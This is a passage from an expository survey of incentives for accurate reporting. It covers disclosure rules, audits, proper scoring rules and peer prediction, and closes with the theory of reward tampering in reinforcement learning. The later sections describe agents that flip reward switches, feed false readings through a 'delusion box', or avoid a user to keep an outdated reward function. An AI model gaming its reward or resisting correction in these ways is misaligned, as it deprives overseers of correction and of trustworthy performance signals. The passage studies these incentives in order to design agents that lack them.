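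Shavell distinguishes such foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is for sale. Under a duty to file, a clinic that expects 50 weighs the fee only against the usefulness of the result. Shavell concludes that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose what they know, but that buyers may look for valuable information only if they are free to keep it to themselves.

If the survey is more expensive, the outcome depends on what the clinics and the authority expect of each other. At £2,500, no clinic buys a survey if the authority pays silent clinics for a score of 50, because the right to discard a bad result is worth only £2,000. If the authority assumes the worst about silent clinics, every clinic buys one. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes two such equilibria in a model where an intermediary sells tests to the owner of an asset. In one, the owner pays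 a high fee for the test. In the other, buyers treat silence as "no news", the price stays at the asset's average value, and the owner never tests. An authority that wants to rely on scepticism therefore has to make clinics believe that it will penalise silence.

Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure assumes that both sides know equally little before the test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop this assumption. In their example, the owner of a house suspects that underground water threatens its foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out. Suppose that a buyer who knew about the water could repair the damage. If owners must disclose what they learn, owners of the worst houses avoid the survey so that their houses pass for average, even though those are the houses where it would be most useful. Owners of better houses pay for surveys that serve only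 to distinguish their houses from the rest. The clinic that has 50 on file and expects a new survey to show 46 has the same reason to avoid it.

Bar-Gill and Porat suggest requiring disclosure only after the parties make the contract. This gives the seller more reason to investigate than immediate disclosure does, but less than a right to stay silent does. The authority could similarly collect results after it has fixed the clinic's payments and never use them to revise those payments. A clinic that expected 46 would then lose only the fee by measuring, and the authority would learn where to send help. However, payments would still depend on outdated figures.

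Compulsory disclosure makes firms reveal every result they have, but fewer firms test their products. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In their model, firms can pay to learn how dangerous their products are, and some can do so more cheaply than others. When disclosure is voluntary, more firms test, and consumers learn of more good results but no bad ones. A firm that discloses nothing loses some customers, but not all, since it may not have tested.

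In this model, firms still have some reason to test under a duty to disclose, because knowing the risk lets them set a better price. The clinic has no such reason, since it receives a flat £500 a point. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can sometimes find out whether a firm has information. For clinics, the survey firm could notify the authority before each survey starts, so that the authority would notice a missing result.

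Mandatory disclosure would be clearly better if regulators could dictate exactly what firms must test, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and to test mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes but no longer. Similarly, an authority could order a survey every year and still leave the clinic to decide how hard to look for families who have moved.

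DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study sellers who start without information and choose what kind of information to produce. They find that pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate. If clinics could choose their own test, the authority might receive many certificates and few exact scores. A higher pass mark can make the market better informed and reduce spending on tests.

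### Measurement at times the payer chooses

The authority can also take the choice of timing away from the clinic. Suppose it sends the survey firm to a random quarter of clinics each year and files every result. This costs £250 per clinic per year. The figures no longer drift upward, because a visit is as likely to replace a figure that is too low as one that is too high.

At this rate, however, the average reading on file is still about three years old. If scores move randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points a year, the typical error is about 17 points. The authority is therefore paying the right total but dividing it wrongly among the clinics. Annual visits to every clinic would remove most of the error but cost four times as much.

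Random timing works only if clinics can neither influence nor predict it. If clinics may also request extra visits, those that have improved will request them and the upward drift will return. If clinics can predict the dates, they can prepare, just as a factory that knows when a regulator measures air pollution can cut its emissions on those days.

A payer that runs its own test also affects what the agent volunteers. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) study a receiver, similar to a payer, that chooses a test and lets the informed side see which one it chose. The receiver does best with a test whose results are partly random, rather than with the most informative test, because the choice of test also changes the informed side's reasons to disclose.

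### Smoothed valuations in hedge funds

Hedge funds are a documented case of stale values. Some of their assets trade so rarely that they often have no current market price, so a fund may have to value them from old prices or estimates. Investors judge the manager by the resulting returns.

The returns that many funds report are unusually smooth, with good months tending to follow good months. According to Institutional Investor's *Is your hedge fund manager too smooth?*, this looked suspicious to Andrew Lo, a finance professor who ran a hedge fund himself. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, set out to explain and measure it. They model the reported return as a weighted average of the true returns in the current month and earlier ones:

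reported return = θ₀·(this month) + θ₁·(last month) + θ₂·(the month before),

where the weights add up to 1. A fund with up-to-date prices would have θ₀ = 1. The weights can be estimated from the pattern of a fund's reported returns, without separate data on its true returns.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the fund's assets lose 10% in one month and then hold steady, it reports losses of about 5%, 3% and 2% over three months. If true returns are independent from month to month, the reported returns vary about 62% as much as the true ones. This makes the Sharpe ratio, a common performance measure that divides the average return above a safe interest rate by the variability of those returns, about 1.6 times too high.

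Getmansky and colleagues applied the model to 908 funds and found that the weights differed considerably between investment styles. They considered several explanations for the smooth returns and concluded that the most likely one is that the funds hold assets that seldom trade. Smooth returns alone don't show strategic behaviour, because a manager who honestly uses the latest available price will produce the same pattern as one who delays bad news.

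Smoothing also creates a different bias from selective updating by clinics. It makes the fund look less risky but leaves its long-run average return unchanged, because the weights add up to 1. Selective updating would produce recorded scores that often rise and almost never fall.

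## The theory of paying for accurate reports

Clinics inflate their figures and keep using old ones because a higher figure earns them more. An authority that eventually learns the true figure can remove that motive by basing payment on how close the report was to it. The squared deduction in the earlier audit formula does this once the bonus is zero, and the clinic's best report is then its honest estimate. But an honest estimate may rest on no evidence, so the authority also needs to know how much its formula pays the clinic for gathering some.

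### What a survey is worth to an honest clinic

Suppose the clinic's staff report a probability r that its true vaccination rate is above 50%. The authority later establishes the answer, x, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and pays the quadratic score, 1 − (x − r)². A clinic that believes the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.8 receives 0.96 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no, so its expected payment is 0.84. Reporting 0.5 would earn a certain 0.75, and reporting 1 would earn an expected 0.8. The quadratic score is a proper scoring rule because, whatever the clinic believes, no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one.

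Let G(q) be the expected payment of a clinic that believes q and reports it. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line in q. Under a proper rule the honest clinic is always on the highest of these lines, so G is convex, meaning that it never bends downward. The converse also holds. Any convex G produces a proper rule through the formula

s(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)·(x − r),

where s is the payment and G′ is the slope of G. This result, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, is the starting point for Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, who use it to express what information is worth to the agent:

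value of information = E[G(posterior)] − G(prior).

The prior is the clinic's belief before it measures, the posterior is its belief afterwards, and E is the average over possible results. Because G is convex, this value is never negative. It is zero if G is straight over the range of beliefs the survey could produce.

Suppose the staff start with a belief of 0.5 and can commission a survey that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The result will move their belief to 0.8 or 0.2. For the quadratic score, G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), so the expected payment rises from 0.75 to 0.84, a gain of 0.09. If the top payment is £10,000, the survey is worth £900 to the clinic. At a price of £2,000, the staff don't buy it, and they truthfully report 0.5. The authority would have to raise the top payment above £22,000 to make the survey worth buying.

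A cruder formula gives the clinic a stronger incentive to pay for the survey. The authority asks the clinic to say "above" or "below" and pays 1 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The clinic's expected payment is 0.5 without the survey and 0.8 with it. At the same top payment, the gain of 0.3 is worth £3,000, which covers the survey fee.

### Why the best curve is a V

Both formulas pay between 0 and 1, but paying for a correct guess makes the survey worth more than three times as much as the quadratic score does. The slope of G at any report equals the payment for yes minus the payment for no, so it lies between −1 and 1 and can rise by at most 2 across the whole range of beliefs. The quadratic score spreads that rise evenly, and much of it falls at beliefs the clinic will never hold. Paying for a correct guess puts the entire rise at 0.5, where the clinic starts, which gives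 G the shape of a V. Any new evidence then moves the clinic up one of the V's arms.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, prove that a V with its kink at the prior is the best rule of this kind. In their model, the agent either acquires one signal or doesn't, payments stay within fixed bounds, and the payer wants to maximize the agent's gain from acquiring the signal. The best rule depends on the prior mean but not on how informative the signal is. The problem came from peer grading, where students need a reason to read each other's work carefully. Li and colleagues had found that the standard scoring rules didn't give them one.

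When the prior isn't 0.5, the V requires unequal prizes. If the clinic thinks there is an 80% chance that its rate is above 50%, the authority should pay 1 for a correct "below" but only 0.25 for a correct "above". Either answer then has an expected payment of 0.2 for a clinic that hasn't measured. The table shows what happens when the authority puts the kink in the wrong place, using the same survey as before.

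| Payment rule | Gain from the survey, prior 0.5 | Gain from the survey, prior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| V with kink at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| V with kink at 0.8 | 0 | 0.12 |

The zeros occur because the survey can't change the clinic's best answer. An unfavourable result lowers a clinic from 0.8 only to 0.5, so under the plain guessing rule it has no reason to switch to "below".

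An authority that doesn't know the prior may therefore prefer the quadratic score. Li and colleagues show that if the best tailored rule would give a gain of c, the quadratic score gives at least c², and no untailored rule can guarantee more than 32c². Since no rule can give more than c, the second bound is informative only for gains below about 0.03. They also find that a payer who estimates the prior mean from past samples loses very little.

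Another drawback of the V is that it is only weakly proper, meaning that honest reporting is a best choice but not the only one. A clinic that believes 0.6 gets the same payments as one that believes 0.9, so the authority learns only which side of the prior the clinic is on. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this with little loss. With nine parts of the guessing rule to one part of the quadratic score, the gain in the clinic's example falls only from 0.30 to 0.28.

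### Agents that choose how much to measure

A clinic can usually decide how large a survey to buy, and the V is poorly suited to that choice because the clinic stops once the evidence points clearly to "above", when further evidence is unlikely to change the answer. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who has to state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. Before answering, the expert may try the coin out as often as they like, but each flip costs them c. An expert who says 50% without flipping is as honest as one who reports an estimate after a million flips, but the forecast is much less precise.

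After n flips, one more flip raises the expected score by roughly G″(p)·p(1 − p)/(2n²), where p is the chance of heads and G″ measures how sharply G bends there. The expert stops when this falls to c. Solving for n and working out the typical error that remains gives an error proportional to

c^(1/4) · [p(1 − p)/G″(p)]^(1/4).

Neyman and colleagues call the average of the second factor over all coins the incentivization index. When each flip costs little enough, a rule with a lower index produces smaller errors. They show that exactly one rule has the lowest index among rules with the same expected payment. The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. By their formula, the average error under this rule is about 7% lower than under the quadratic rule.

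The error shrinks only with the fourth root of the payments, so the authority must multiply the payments by sixteen to halve it. The choice of payment formula affects the error much less than the size of the payments does, at least among formulas that are curved everywhere.

Often the payer doesn't know what evidence the agent can get. Chen and Yu look for the rule with the largest gain in the worst case, and they limit the expected payment rather than each payment. If the payer can list finitely many possible signals, the best G consists of straight pieces with kinks between them. If the agent keeps learning and each signal moves its belief only slightly, the quadratic score is best under general conditions, but the logarithmic rule is best for coin flips. A flip moves beliefs less when the coin is nearly certain to land one way, and the logarithmic rule bends more sharply there by just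 enough to compensate. However, the loss for a confident mistake under the logarithmic rule is unlimited, so a payer who can't collect money from the agent can't use it.

The simplest way to pay for a report on a quantity such as the vaccination rate itself is a fixed prize if the report is within a certain distance of the truth, and nothing otherwise. Wu (2024), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, considers an agent that chooses how precisely to measure a continuous quantity and a payer with a fixed budget and no other use for the money. Wu gives the exact condition on measurement errors under which offering the whole budget as the prize produces the greatest possible precision, whatever precision costs the agent. Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition, as do most of the error distributions that economists commonly use.

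The clinic's incentive then depends on how close its report must be to win the prize. If it is choosing between the earlier surveys of 100 and 400 children, with standard errors of 4 and 2 points, a tolerance of 10 points gives it almost no reason to choose the larger one, because the smaller survey already wins 99% of the time. With a tolerance of 2.7 points, the larger survey raises the chance of winning from about 50% to 82%, so a prize of about £18,600 increases the clinic's expected winnings by enough to cover the extra £6,000 cost. Unlike a bonus for reaching a score of 50, such a prize never makes a clinic prefer a noisier measure.

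### Several questions, and learning over time

An authority may want to know about ten vaccines at once. Suppose that an afternoon with the records gives the clinic a 10% chance of settling the yes-or-no question about each vaccine, and that the clinic otherwise has no idea of the answer. If the authority averages ten separate scores, the afternoon raises the clinic's expected payment by only 0.05. If the clinic may instead look at the records and then choose one vaccine to be scored on, the expected gain is 0.33, because the clinic has a 65% chance of being certain about at least one. Li and colleagues prove that the advantage of letting the clinic choose, compared with averaging, can grow in proportion to the number of questions.

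This scheme works because a single afternoon's work covers all the vaccines. If staff could investigate them one by one, they would stop at the first certain answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives each task its own cost. For one task that costs c and settles its question with probability p, the smallest sufficient budget is 2c/p. An investigation that costs £500 and succeeds half the time therefore needs a budget of £2,000. The payer offers £2,000 for a right answer, £1,000 for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. For many tasks, the paper shows that one of two simple rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best result. One rule adds up the separate scores and caps the total, which suits agents who will succeed at many tasks. The other pays the full prize for passing a threshold and nothing below it.

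Learning over time creates a different problem, because the kink should be at the agent's current belief, and that belief keeps changing. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies an analyst who spends months looking for a red flag in a company's accounts. Every month without one makes the company look a little safer. If the rewards rise over time to keep the analyst working, the analyst could instead idle and later lie about what the search had found, which Li and Libgober call "shirk-and-lie".

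A single report at the end, scored by a fixed rule, is enough when finding nothing leaves the analyst's belief unchanged, when a discovery settles the question, or when discoveries can support only one answer. If discoveries are inconclusive and can support either answer, a long search may require rewards that depend on when the analyst reports.

### Agents that dislike risk

All these gains are averages, but a cautious clinic also cares about risk. Under the quadratic score, a clinic that honestly reports a belief of 0.8 risks being paid only 0.36, while reporting 0.5 guarantees 0.75. A sufficiently risk-averse clinic will therefore report 0.5, so the quadratic score isn't proper for it. The problem is smaller for a language model trained with a scoring rule, since standard training methods aim to maximize average reward.

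*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) derives the best rule for a yes-or-no question when the payer knows how risk-averse the agent is. The kink remains at the prior, and only the payment sizes change. The paper also identifies the rules that stay proper at every level of risk aversion. Apart from special payments for claims of certainty, these rules either ignore the report or pay a fixed higher amount if the outcome the agent called more likely occurs. The crude guessing rule is of the second kind, so it is more robust to risk aversion than the quadratic score.

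Moderate risk aversion can strengthen an agent's reason to measure. In an example with a signal that is right 75% of the time, Liu and Saona find that the guessing rule makes information worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral agent and 0.263 to a moderately risk-averse one. The value falls towards zero as risk aversion grows further. A moderately cautious agent values the better chance of the prize, but an extremely cautious one considers only the worst outcome, which is being paid nothing whether or not it measures.

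A payer who doesn't know the agent's attitude to risk can pay in lottery tickets, so that a better score raises the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that such schemes guarantee honesty on the single assumption that the agent has no stake of its own in the outcome.

### When nobody learns the truth

The authority may never discover the true rate. If it has even a small survey of its own, it can compare the clinic's report with that. Wu shows that the prize for coming close remains the best rule when the errors in both the report and the survey are normally distributed. If the authority has no data of its own, it can still compare agents' reports with each other. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to do this, called peer prediction, in 2005.

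Two surveyors, Ann and Ben, separately check whether a district's rate is above 50%, and each is right 80% of the time. The chance that Ben finds "above" is 68% if Ann does too (both right, or both wrong) and 32% if she finds "below". The authority converts Ann's answer into the corresponding forecast of Ben's answer and pays her the quadratic score for that forecast. As long as Ben works honestly, Ann expects 0.78 for an honest answer and 0.65 for the opposite one. She would expect 0.72 for answering without doing the survey, so doing it and answering honestly raises her expected payment by about 0.06.

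All of this assumes that Ben works honestly. If Ben always says "above" without leaving his desk, Ann's best reply is to do the same, and each receives 0.90. This uninformative equilibrium pays more than the honest one and saves the cost of the surveys. Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested a mechanism of this type in an online experiment in 2014. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players who received no such payments told the truth. This counts against the argument that strangers will coordinate on honesty because it is the obvious choice.

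Under Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how often others will give each answer. Respondents earn more for accurate predictions and for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If 60% say "above" when the average prediction was 45%, that answer earns log(60/45), or about 0.29, while "below" earns −0.32. Honest respondents do well because anyone who found "above" has seen evidence for it that others may lack, and so expects the group to underestimate how common that finding is. If everybody says "above" and predicts that everybody will, the answer earns log(1), which is zero. Prelec proved that in a large group with a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score for answers. Unlike in the original peer prediction scheme, the authority doesn't need to know the prior.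 It does need many respondents, though, and nobody else can report on a clinic's records if only the clinic has access to them.

With only two surveyors, the authority can compare their reports across several districts. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh suggested in 2013 that the payer reward agreement on the same task and subtract agreement across different tasks. If half of all districts are above the line, honest surveyors agree 68% of the time about the same district and 50% of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.18 on average. Surveyors who always say "above" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn 0.

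This rule removes the reward for blind agreement, but not for agreement on a shared cue that takes little effort to find. If Ann and Ben both copy last year's published figure for each district, and half of those figures were above the line, they agree every time about the same district and half the time about different ones. They earn the difference, 0.5, which is nearly three times the honest payment. Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that where such cues exist, a payer that can verify some reports may need fewer checks if it pays a flat amount for the unverified ones than if it compares them with each other. Peer comparison is therefore a weak substitute for an audit when everyone can copy the same old figure.

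### Agents that can change the answer

A clinic has far more influence than a surveyor over a district's vaccination rate. Because G is convex, it is highest at an end of the range, where the agent is certain. Under the quadratic score, a clinic that puts the probability at 0.5 earns 0.75 on average, and one that knows the answer earns 1. Staff could become certain by measuring, or by making sure that the rate stays below 50%, which may take no more than cancelling the reminders. With a top payment of £10,000, becoming certain is worth £2,500 under the quadratic score and £5,000 under the guessing rule. The guessing rule, which pays most for a survey, therefore also pays more for rigging the result.

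The authority can offset the gain from sabotage by adding a bonus if the rate turns out to be above 50%. Because the bonus depends only on the outcome, it adds the same amount on average whether or not the clinic measures, so it doesn't change a risk-neutral clinic's best report or the value of a survey. Under the guessing rule, a bonus of £10,000 is just enough to remove any gain from sabotage. It doubles the most the authority might have to pay, while the survey is still worth only £3,000 to the clinic. In 2009, Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo described which proper scoring rules never reward harmful actions. They also found that when many forecasters could each do harm, protecting against all of them can multiply the cost by roughly the number of forecasters.

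The bonus also gives the clinic a stake in the outcome. A risk-averse clinic could then predict "below" as insurance, because that forecast pays out when the bonus doesn't.

Forecasts of a continuous rate create a less obvious conflict. Under a squared deduction, a clinic that predicted 80% and finds in February that it is heading for 84% loses money if it keeps vaccinating at the same pace. If it also earns £500 for each point of the audited rate, and the deduction has its original strength of 0.25, it gains from extra vaccinations until it is 4 points above its forecast and loses from any beyond that.

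The payer's response to a forecast can also interfere with accurate reporting. Suppose the authority sends a support team to any clinic that reports less than a 50% chance of ending the year above the line, and the team raises that chance from 30% to 70%. A clinic that reports 30% gets the team, so its chance becomes 70%, while one that reports 70% gets no team, so its chance stays at 30%. Under the quadratic score, the clinic does best by reporting 50%, although it believes the chance is 30% without the team and 70% with it.

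None of this arises if the authority asks only about a rate that is already fixed, such as last month's, because the staff can no longer change who was vaccinated. They may still be able to change the records the authority will use to check.

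## The theory of reward tampering in reinforcement learning

A clinic may be able to alter its records, but it can't rewrite the authority's payment formula. A reinforcement learning agent may be able to alter both its measurements and its reward function, because the sensors are part of the world it acts in and the reward function is software. Theorists have looked for agent designs that remove the gain from tampering. Some of these also give the agent a reason to get an outdated reward function corrected, while others give it a reason to keep the old one.

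### What a diagram can rule out

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) works out an agent's possible incentives from the arrows, without any numbers.

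The later analysis of tampering by Everitt and colleagues is based on two rules. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. If every chain from that thing to the reward passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that thing is to make it more informative.

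Suppose a clinic commissions a survey that only its staff will see, to decide which families to remind. The result can affect the clinic's income only through that decision, so the clinic gains nothing by distorting it and may gain from a larger sample. If the result also goes to the authority and determines the clinic's payment, it affects the clinic's income in a second way that doesn't depend on any decision by the clinic, and the clinic may then earn more by inflating it.

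An agent may also gain nothing from tampering, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. A clinic already above the scheme's upper limit gains nothing from reporting a higher figure, although the arrow from figure to payment remains. Similarly, an agent has no reason to change a reward function that already gives the maximum in every situation. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. For problems with a single decision, the 2019 paper shows that no diagram test could rule out more without numbers, because once useless information has been deleted, any remaining chain of arrows to the reward creates an incentive for at least some choice of numbers.

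The same paper counts an observation as useful to an agent if making it before the decision would raise the highest reward the agent can expect. In one example, a program recommends how many calories a user should eat. The right answer depends on the user's physical activity, which the program can't measure directly, so a step count from a fitness tracker is useful. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone doesn't help a program that already has the step count, because it adds no information. If obtaining the estimate reduced the agent's reward, the agent would do better without it.

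### An outdated reward function

Everitt and colleagues apply the rules to a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds in which the reward function can change. The reward at each step is

θ_d · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r · (rocks in the goal area),

where θ_d and θ_r are each either +1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds, so θ_d should be +1 and θ_r should be −1. At the start, however, the function has the signs the wrong way round and rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both signs. The grid also has a switch for each sign, and the agent can flip either by standing on it.

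The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, an agent that collects only the diamond receives 1 per step under the corrected function, and an agent that collects only the rocks receives 2 under the outdated one. A standard agent, which maximises the reward it will actually receive, flips the sign for diamonds so that both signs are positive, collects everything and receives 3 per step, although the result is worth −1 under the function that the designer intended.

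This counts as tampering only because the user takes for granted that the agent won't walk around the user or touch the switches. In an ordinary mathematical description of the grid, the switches are objects like any others, and flipping one is a good move.

### Agents that judge the future by today's function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. It maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_k) over future steps t, where S_t is the state of the world at step t and θ_k denotes the signs in force at step k. A standard agent would instead use θ_t, the signs in force at each later step. Flipping a switch no longer helps the agent, because it scores future states using the current signs.

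However, the agent's later decisions will follow later reward functions. Suppose the agent foresees this while it still has the outdated function. If it passes the user, it will go on to collect the diamond and leave the rocks, an outcome the outdated function values at −1 per step. If it walks around the user, it will collect the rocks, which the outdated function values at 2. It therefore avoids both the user and the switches, and keeps the outdated function permanently. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued on similar grounds in 2008 that AI systems would protect their goals from change.

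Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it, if three assumptions hold. First, the function must not affect the world directly. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the function must not carry information about how the world will behave, or the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction. Third, the reward for a future state must depend only on that state, not on which function is in force when the state arrives.

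Another agent also uses the current reward function but plans as if it would follow that function throughout. It ignores how later changes to the function would affect its own behaviour, so it has no reason to prevent or cause them. This result requires only the first and third assumptions. In the grid, the agent neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it collects diamonds as intended.

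That good outcome depends on the user's square being on the agent's direct route. An agent that is indifferent to correction will accept it along the way but won't take an extra step to get it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep collecting rocks.

Which agent is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes to the function or about being unable to change it. Existing learning methods may already behave like one of the two. SARSA learns from the action the agent will actually take next, while Q-learning learns from the best action it could take next. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA take future changes to the function into account, while Q-learning ignores them.

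### Agents that learn what the user intends

In the design Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent actively seeks correction. Its objective is the intended reward function, which it never sees, and it uses the user's messages only as evidence about that function. Every chain from a message to the reward passes through the agent's own decisions, so by the second rule the agent gains from influencing messages only when it makes them more informative.

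Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds, and that collecting the other kind of item counts against it. Before it hears from the user, its expected reward is zero whatever it collects. Afterward, it can expect 1.5 per step, the average of 2 for rocks and 1 for the diamond, so it visits the user at once. It gains nothing by flipping a switch, because that doesn't change what the user wants. The agent also benefits from accurate messages, since it could expect only 0.9 per step if they were right 80% of the time.

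The claim requires that messages have no direct effect on the world or on the reward, and that they reveal only what the user wants. It also does not specify how the agent obtains its information. Everitt and colleagues mention, for example, an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

The weak point is how the agent interprets messages. To learn from them, it needs a rule for how likely each message is under each possible intended reward. The agent can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply it. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative or trust a message that it has corrupted.

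A counterfactual agent avoids this problem. The designer chooses a fixed, harmless course of action, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if it had followed that course, and maximises that function in the real world. Flipping a switch can't change what would have happened, so under the same three assumptions as before, the agent's only reason to influence the real function is to learn more about the hypothetical one. It can learn from experience how users update reward functions, as long as they would update them the same way in the hypothetical case.

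This agent may ignore corrections that respond to its own behaviour. If it does something new and harmful and the user then changes the reward function, the change has no effect on the agent, because the user would not have made it if the agent had stood still. The table compares the designs on the grid with one diamond and two rocks, and gives the value of the result under the intended reward function after the agent has finished collecting.

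| Agent | What it does about the user | What it collects | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Relies on the switches instead | Everything | −1 |
| Current function, foresees changes | Walks around the user | Rocks | −2 |
| Current function, ignores changes | Passes the user if that is the direct route | Diamond | 1 |
| Direct learner | Visits the user at once | Diamond | 1 |
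| Counterfactual | Predicts the user's correction | Diamond | 1 |

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues studied what happens when an agent can steer what it learns. Suppose the agent can consult either of two users, and the one it consults decides the reward function. It already knows that one will choose rocks and the other diamonds. Its work so far is worth 5 under the rock function and 1 under the diamond function. The diamond user is close by, but reaching the rock user means abandoning work worth 1 under either function. The agent therefore receives 1 if it consults the diamond user and 4 if it consults the rock user. It does better by consulting the rock user, even though this reduces the value of its work under both functions.

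Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change which function it learns on average. They call it uninfluenceable if the agent learns its function only by discovering facts about its environment, and they prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Everitt and colleagues describe direct and counterfactual learning as two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. To guard against mistakes in the learning process, they suggest making the agent ignore future changes to that process, so that the user can still replace it.

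### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent with a correct and secure reward function may still be able to feed that function false information. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to produce any observation.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1. If the agent assigns probability P to having such a box, using the box yields an average reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone yields at most P·r + (1 − P), where r is the average reward the agent expects without the box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9.

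Paying an agent for correct predictions doesn't help, because an agent rewarded for predicting its own observations programs the box to produce a predictable sequence and is then almost always right. A clinic gains in the same way when it cancels its reminders to be sure of its forecast. Of the four agents Ring and Orseau consider, only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It gains most from observations it didn't expect, since these eliminate the most theories about the world, and it can learn nothing from a sequence it wrote itself. But such an agent has no particular reason to measure the quantity a designer cares about. Ring and Orseau support most of their results with informal arguments rather than full proofs.

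The reward seeker can fake its reward without blinding itself to the rest of its environment. If the environment can also alter the agent's program, Ring and Orseau argue, the agent may behave exactly like one whose only purpose is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and can fall only if something interferes. It would then have good reason to measure threats to itself accurately, but no reason to measure its performance on the task.

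Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to falsify a sensor's readings when it shares the sensor with the reward function, since it may need accurate readings to navigate. Clinic staff would have the same problem if they had to plan their reminders from the inflated figures they report. With separate sensors, the agent can feed false readings to the reward function and still get accurate ones itself, just as a dishonest clinic can keep an accurate private count.

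The protection is only partial, because the agent gives up accuracy whenever a false reading earns it more reward. In the grid, the agent sees four squares at a time and can add a fake diamond to each. It earns the most by covering all four with fakes and then walking to the goal area, which is a few steps away.

A reward function that depends on the entire history of actions and observations could in principle prevent this by rewarding only one exact sequence of moves. In the grid, the agent would have to take one step up, go right, and then stop. But a designer who already knows the right sequence could program it directly.

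### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Ring and Orseau's reward seeker uses the box because its utility depends on what it observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead. The agent first learns how its actions, its observations and the state of the world are related, then values outcomes by the state it infers. Since its model includes the fact that the box produces false observations, using the box can't convince the agent that the world has improved, and only makes it less certain about the state of the world.

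In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that takes a new random value every four steps and holds it until the next draw. The agent earns 1 at each step if its previous action matched the current value, and nothing otherwise. An agent that keeps observing the variable is right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875 per step. An agent that blocks its own view averages 0.5. This scheme resembles the one that paid the clinic for a correct guess and so gave it a strong reason to buy a survey, except that the agent's own model replaces the audit.

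If the world were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model of it would have no reason to keep observing. In Hibbard's other example, a 1% chance at each step that the world departs from its regular cycle is enough to keep the agent observing.

An agent that must match a changing variable also has an unusually good reason to measure it, since every reading helps with the next action. Hibbard elsewhere mentions an agent that receives a utility of 1 while John Smith is healthy. If the agent can't affect his health, examining him doesn't raise its expected utility, just as the plain bonus gave the clinic no reason to buy a survey. Rewarding beliefs removes the gain from false readings, but the agent will spend resources on accurate ones only if they improve its decisions.

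The designer also must specify the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so a description such as "John Smith" must later match something in the model. Hibbard concedes that there may be no match, and that two examples don't prove a general result. The model must be accurate too. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head, and suggests that agents with bad models will fail in simple ways like this long before wireheading becomes a concern.

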